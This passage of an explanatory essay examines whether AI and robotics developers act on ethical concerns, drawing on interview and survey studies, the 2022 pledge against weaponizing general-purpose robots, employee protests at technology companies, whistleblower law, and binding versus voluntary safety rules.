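
Knowing about a real scandal may have mattered more than reading the code. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen case would have written the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would have. McNamara and colleagues didn't assign this knowledge at random, so students who follow the news may already have been more careful. An inexpensive experiment could test the effect of such knowledge on roboticists. One group could read a set of principles and another the investigators' report on the Tempe crash, before both review the same design.

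### What 40 developers said in interviews

An experiment with invented dilemmas can't show where developers turn when they face a real one. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2023) draws on interviews held between February and October 2022 with 40 AI developers around the world, including several in robotics.

Twenty-seven of them had been unsure at least once in the previous five years about the ethical thing to do with a dataset or model. The interviewer asked where they had gone for help, or would go. Fifteen named colleagues and 11 named managers, while nine said there was nowhere to go. Only four had experts they could ask, and only one would have asked the people the system affected. Nobody mentioned consulting an ethics code, although nearly a hundred codes for AI existed by then.

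Griffin and colleagues found that nearly all of the developers knew about ethical debates in their field but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were making themselves. The scoring rule for the late-braking hospital robot was probably one such decision. The interviewees' training had done little to prepare them for these decisions. Eleven had no ethics training, and the 16 who had some at work described sessions on privacy, data security and research integrity. Everyone who was asked thought developers should learn about ethics, but several disliked the idea of a separate course and wanted help during their daily work.

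The developers also brought up three main barriers to acting more wisely:

- **Speed.** Companies wanted to release products first and consider ethics later. One robotics developer favoured this order, and thought engineers should get the science working before making a robot more ethical.
- **Narrow attention.** Another robotics developer said that getting anything to work at all took up most of people's thinking.
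- **Incentives.** This was the most common barrier. Companies rewarded profit and a good reputation, so a concern might count only if it could lead to bad publicity.

Leaving ethics until later is risky with a robot that learns. By the time the hospital robot works well enough for anyone to consider how patients feel about it, it may have spent months learning from a bad scoring rule, and the company may have promised customers the delivery times the rule produced.

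The interviewees had volunteered to talk about ethics, so they were probably more interested in it than most developers. Their answers are good evidence of what can get in the way of conscientious developers, but not of how common such developers are.

### Two and a half hours of Socratic dialogue

If developers dislike ethics courses, a guided discussion of a case from their own work might suit them better. *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI* (Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe, 2025) describes a case study of this approach. Seven employees of a Dutch bank, four of them data scientists, spent about two and a half hours with a professional facilitator discussing how far they wanted a machine to go in tracking down crime.

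The group chose a case that one of them had experienced. A customer with an Arabic surname had donated to an Islamic foundation, and her bank's automated system had frozen her account. The employee who took her call found her explanation plausible, but had to tell her that the freeze was related to terrorism and transfer her to another department. It later turned out that she had done nothing wrong. Each participant described what they would have felt, thought and done in the employee's place, and the group then tried to turn its judgments into general rules.

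The participants disagreed in ways that a list of principles usually doesn't show. One data scientist would have been fairly comfortable with transferring the call, while another would have wanted to protect the customer from the system and find out how often it was wrong. Some thought judging criminality required empathy, but others wanted to keep empathy out except when the machine was uncertain.

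Wilders and colleagues conclude that the session cultivated the virtues in Hagendorff's framework, including practical wisdom and the courage to speak up. This goes further than their evidence, which was a note-taker's minutes of one session, with no comparison group and no measure of what anyone did afterwards. The researchers, not the participants, identified the virtues in what people said. The study shows that developers can have a serious moral discussion at work, but not that they later build anything differently.

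The bank's employee had also noticed the moral problem during the call, consulted a manager and received the same instruction. More moral awareness wouldn't have helped her customer unless someone had changed the procedure.

### From concern to action

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers in 2022 about ethical concerns they already had, and interviewed 21 of them. Military use was the most common concern, raised by 17 people. Among those who described the system they had worked on, navigation software for autonomous drones came up most often.

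How much the engineers could achieve depended heavily on how much of the business they questioned. A developer who reported an error in safety simulations for construction cranes got an immediate investigation. Objecting to a requested feature was harder. One engineer's boss wanted to track employees through an app on their own phones, and the engineer suggested switching the tracking off whenever employees left the site. The boss shared the worry about privacy but rejected the change as too much work. Engineers who objected to a whole product or business model could propose little except closing it down.

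Some engineers succeeded by giving a business reason. One who disliked a plan to identify people from their faces argued that the team was too small for it, and persuaded managers to build a system that only checked whether two pictures showed the same person. Others refused outright. An engineer working on hospital software told a manager to fire him if necessary, because he wouldn't release a rushed update that could endanger patients, and management reconsidered. Resigning had mixed results. One company hired a replacement, while a client elsewhere cancelled the project after a contractor left.

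Money and immigration status affected who could take such risks. One interviewee no longer needed the salary after their father's life insurance paid out. Engineers on US work visas might have to find another job quickly or leave the country. Olson (2025) similarly warns in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* that relying on individuals to raise ethical concerns is unsustainable without institutional support.

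Widder and colleagues recruited people who had concerns, so their study can't show how many engineers would refuse. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) come closer in *A New Digital Divide?*, which surveyed 421 developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024. The developers were asked what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could help surveil citizens. Of these, 74% said they would build it, and 26% said they would refuse or take the matter to someone higher up. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

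The developers also only said what they would do, and Miklian and Hoelscher describe the sample as exploratory. People often sound more principled in surveys than they are at work, so the real share who comply could be higher. But many security features have legitimate uses, and some developers who said yes may have had those in mind. In IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), Andrew Duca, founder of a cryptocurrency tax software company, suggests that high salaries and fear of not finding another job keep many developers quiet.

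A minority of 26% could still matter. If each developer on a team of ten had an independent 26% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be $1 - 0.74^{10}$, or about 95%. Colleagues share a manager and influence one another, so the real figure is probably lower. But many teams may still contain someone willing to object, and for them the company's response to the objection matters more than making every developer more willing to object. In the same survey, 81% said that their chief executive's or founder's beliefs influenced their products a fair amount or a great deal.

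Giving developers more power over products wouldn't necessarily give the public more control, either. Selling and Strimling (2026) report in *Shaping AI from within* that AI developers' values and political views differ significantly from the general public's.

### The 2022 pledge not to arm robots

Companies have more leverage than individual employees, and robot makers have used it jointly. On 6 October 2022, six organisations signed an open letter against arming general-purpose robots, as Fortune (2022) reported. The signatories were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids.

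The letter *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, which the signatory ANYbotics still publishes, responded to people who had publicly fixed weapons to robots they had bought. The signatories promised not to weaponize their advanced mobile robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They made weaker promises to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to "explore" technical features that might reduce the risk. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce the law. The letter set up no body to check on the signatories and no penalty for breaking the pledge.

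Boston Dynamics has turned part of the pledge from a moral commitment into a contract term that customers must accept. Its *Spot® Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2023) voids the warranty of buyers who intentionally use the robot dog to harm or intimidate a person or animal, or as a weapon. Losing a warranty would hardly deter an army, though it might make a small company reconsider. The terms also allow sales for public safety if the customer prepares a communications strategy and reviews it with Boston Dynamics. Police forces can therefore buy the robot, since the pledge was about weapons, not policing.

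A maker's pledge may do little to control how its robots are used. Unitree has said that its robots are for civilian use, but Martina (2026), in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, reports that Chinese state television has shown an armed Unitree robot accompanying troops on an exercise. In June 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies, which limits the American military's future use of its technology.

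The broadcast doesn't prove that Unitree armed the robot or knew that anyone would. But if Unitree did neither, its promise to review customers evidently didn't keep the robot from being armed. Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and its Go2 model costs $1,600. At that volume and price, even a willing company would find it difficult to check what every buyer intends, and buyers can resell the robots.

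Companies that didn't sign have pursued military customers. Ghost Robotics, whose founder worked on the same American military research that Unitree's designs drew on, supplies robots to US special forces. Tangermann (2026), in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*, reports that the San Francisco company Foundation signed a $24 million Pentagon contract to develop humanoid soldiers. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reports that experts dispute Foundation's claims about its contracts and battlefield deployments, which also conflict with federal records. The size of this market is therefore uncertain, but companies clearly want to enter it. In Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026), the head of a firm testing humanoids in Ukraine says they could go to war as early as 2027.

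Nobody can count the sales that signatories turned down, so it is hard to say how many armed robots the pledge has prevented. It may well have kept some companies' engineers from working on weapons, but it couldn't stop a customer from adding a gun or a competitor from selling an armed robot. In their letter, the signatories admit that their commitment isn't enough and ask policymakers to prohibit misuse. Robert Playter, then head of Boston Dynamics, also asked for such a policy in a statement quoted by The Robot Report. Four years later, governments still haven't agreed on international rules for autonomous weapons.

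### Refusals at technology companies

Employees have sometimes changed a company's policy by acting together. In 2018, thousands of Google's staff objected to a Pentagon contract for software that analysed drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It dropped that commitment in February 2025, almost seven years later, and management could do so without asking the staff who had fought for it.

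Microsoft staff protested in 2025 against the company's work for the Israeli military, and Microsoft dismissed several of them. That September, it cut off an Israeli military unit's access to some services after a newspaper reported that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The protests may have contributed to this decision, but their effect is difficult to separate from that of the newspaper's report.

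A customer can also punish a company for refusing a request. In February 2026, Anthropic would not let the American military use its AI models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and OpenAI said the agreement contained similar limits. These companies sell software rather than robots, but a robot maker would have the same problem if a large customer could punish it for refusing and buy from somebody else.

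### Protection for whistleblowers

Developers who can't persuade their managers may consider going to the authorities. According to McNamara and colleagues, some Volkswagen engineers objected to the cheating software internally but didn't report it to regulators. Several of the 40 interviewed AI developers also knew what was right but couldn't do it. Three of them left their team or company and said whistleblowing hadn't been a realistic option. Another expected a whistleblower to struggle to find work again, even with the public's approval.

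The law can reduce this risk. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law in fields including product safety. They can go directly to the authorities, and an employer that then dismisses them must prove it had another reason.

Suppose an engineer at the hospital robot's manufacturer finds that patients have begun to hurry out of its way, and her manager tells her to leave this out of the risk assessment. The omission would probably breach machinery law, so the directive would protect her if she reported it. If the manager instead records the hazard and judges it acceptable, she may have no breach to report, although the directive also covers conduct that defeats a law's purpose. British law would help her more here, because the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 can protect a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is in danger,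 even if nobody has broken a rule.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It protects certain safety staff at AI developers who report catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It would not protect an engineer who reported that a robot makes patients fall one at a time. That engineer would have to rely on California's general labour law, which protects employees who report violations of other laws.

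These protections are most useful when a company is trying to hide something illegal or dangerous. They do little for a developer who objects to a lawful and publicly announced product, such as an armed robot for an army. That developer needs a right to refuse the work. One respondent to Widder and colleagues worked under a company policy that let staff opt out of any project involving military use. A legislature could require large employers to offer the same choice. This would protect the developer's conscience, but the company could still give the work to someone else.

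### Do binding rules change more?

A useful study would compare similar engineering teams, some under a binding rule and others under a voluntary one. Good comparisons are rare because legislators don't assign rules at random. They tend to regulate industries after serious accidents, and accidents change how engineers work even without a new law. The developer who reported the error in crane simulations got a quick response because several cranes had recently been in high-profile accidents.

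The interviews give some evidence that developers pay more attention to law than to codes. One developer said there was no time for ethics and that people only asked whether they were complying with the relevant law. This suggests that a legal requirement can influence a team that would ignore a guideline. It also fits Hagendorff's warning that people may stop thinking once they have complied.

The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows that a binding rule isn't enough by itself. The emissions limits were law, but engineers wrote software to evade them because they could predict how inspectors would test the cars. The scandal had cost the company about $30 billion by 2018. A robot maker could cheat in much the same way if inspectors always used the same corridor and the same test dummy, so regulators need to vary their tests and check robots that are already in use.

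Voluntary commitments can also work. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised American regulators that they would fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all new cars by September 2022. By the end of 2023, all 20 had. The promise was specific and had a deadline, a safety institute published each company's progress, and buyers had reason to want the feature. Regulators still adopted a binding rule in 2024, with stricter performance requirements that included braking for pedestrians in the dark.

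The pledge on armed robots had none of these advantages. It set no deadline, nobody reported on each company's progress, and some customers wanted what it ruled out. The late-braking problem is closer to the carmakers' case. Manufacturers could promise to test every hospital robot with people on crutches before selling it, and publish the results. If some refused or did the tests badly, legislators would at least have a worked-out test they could make compulsory.
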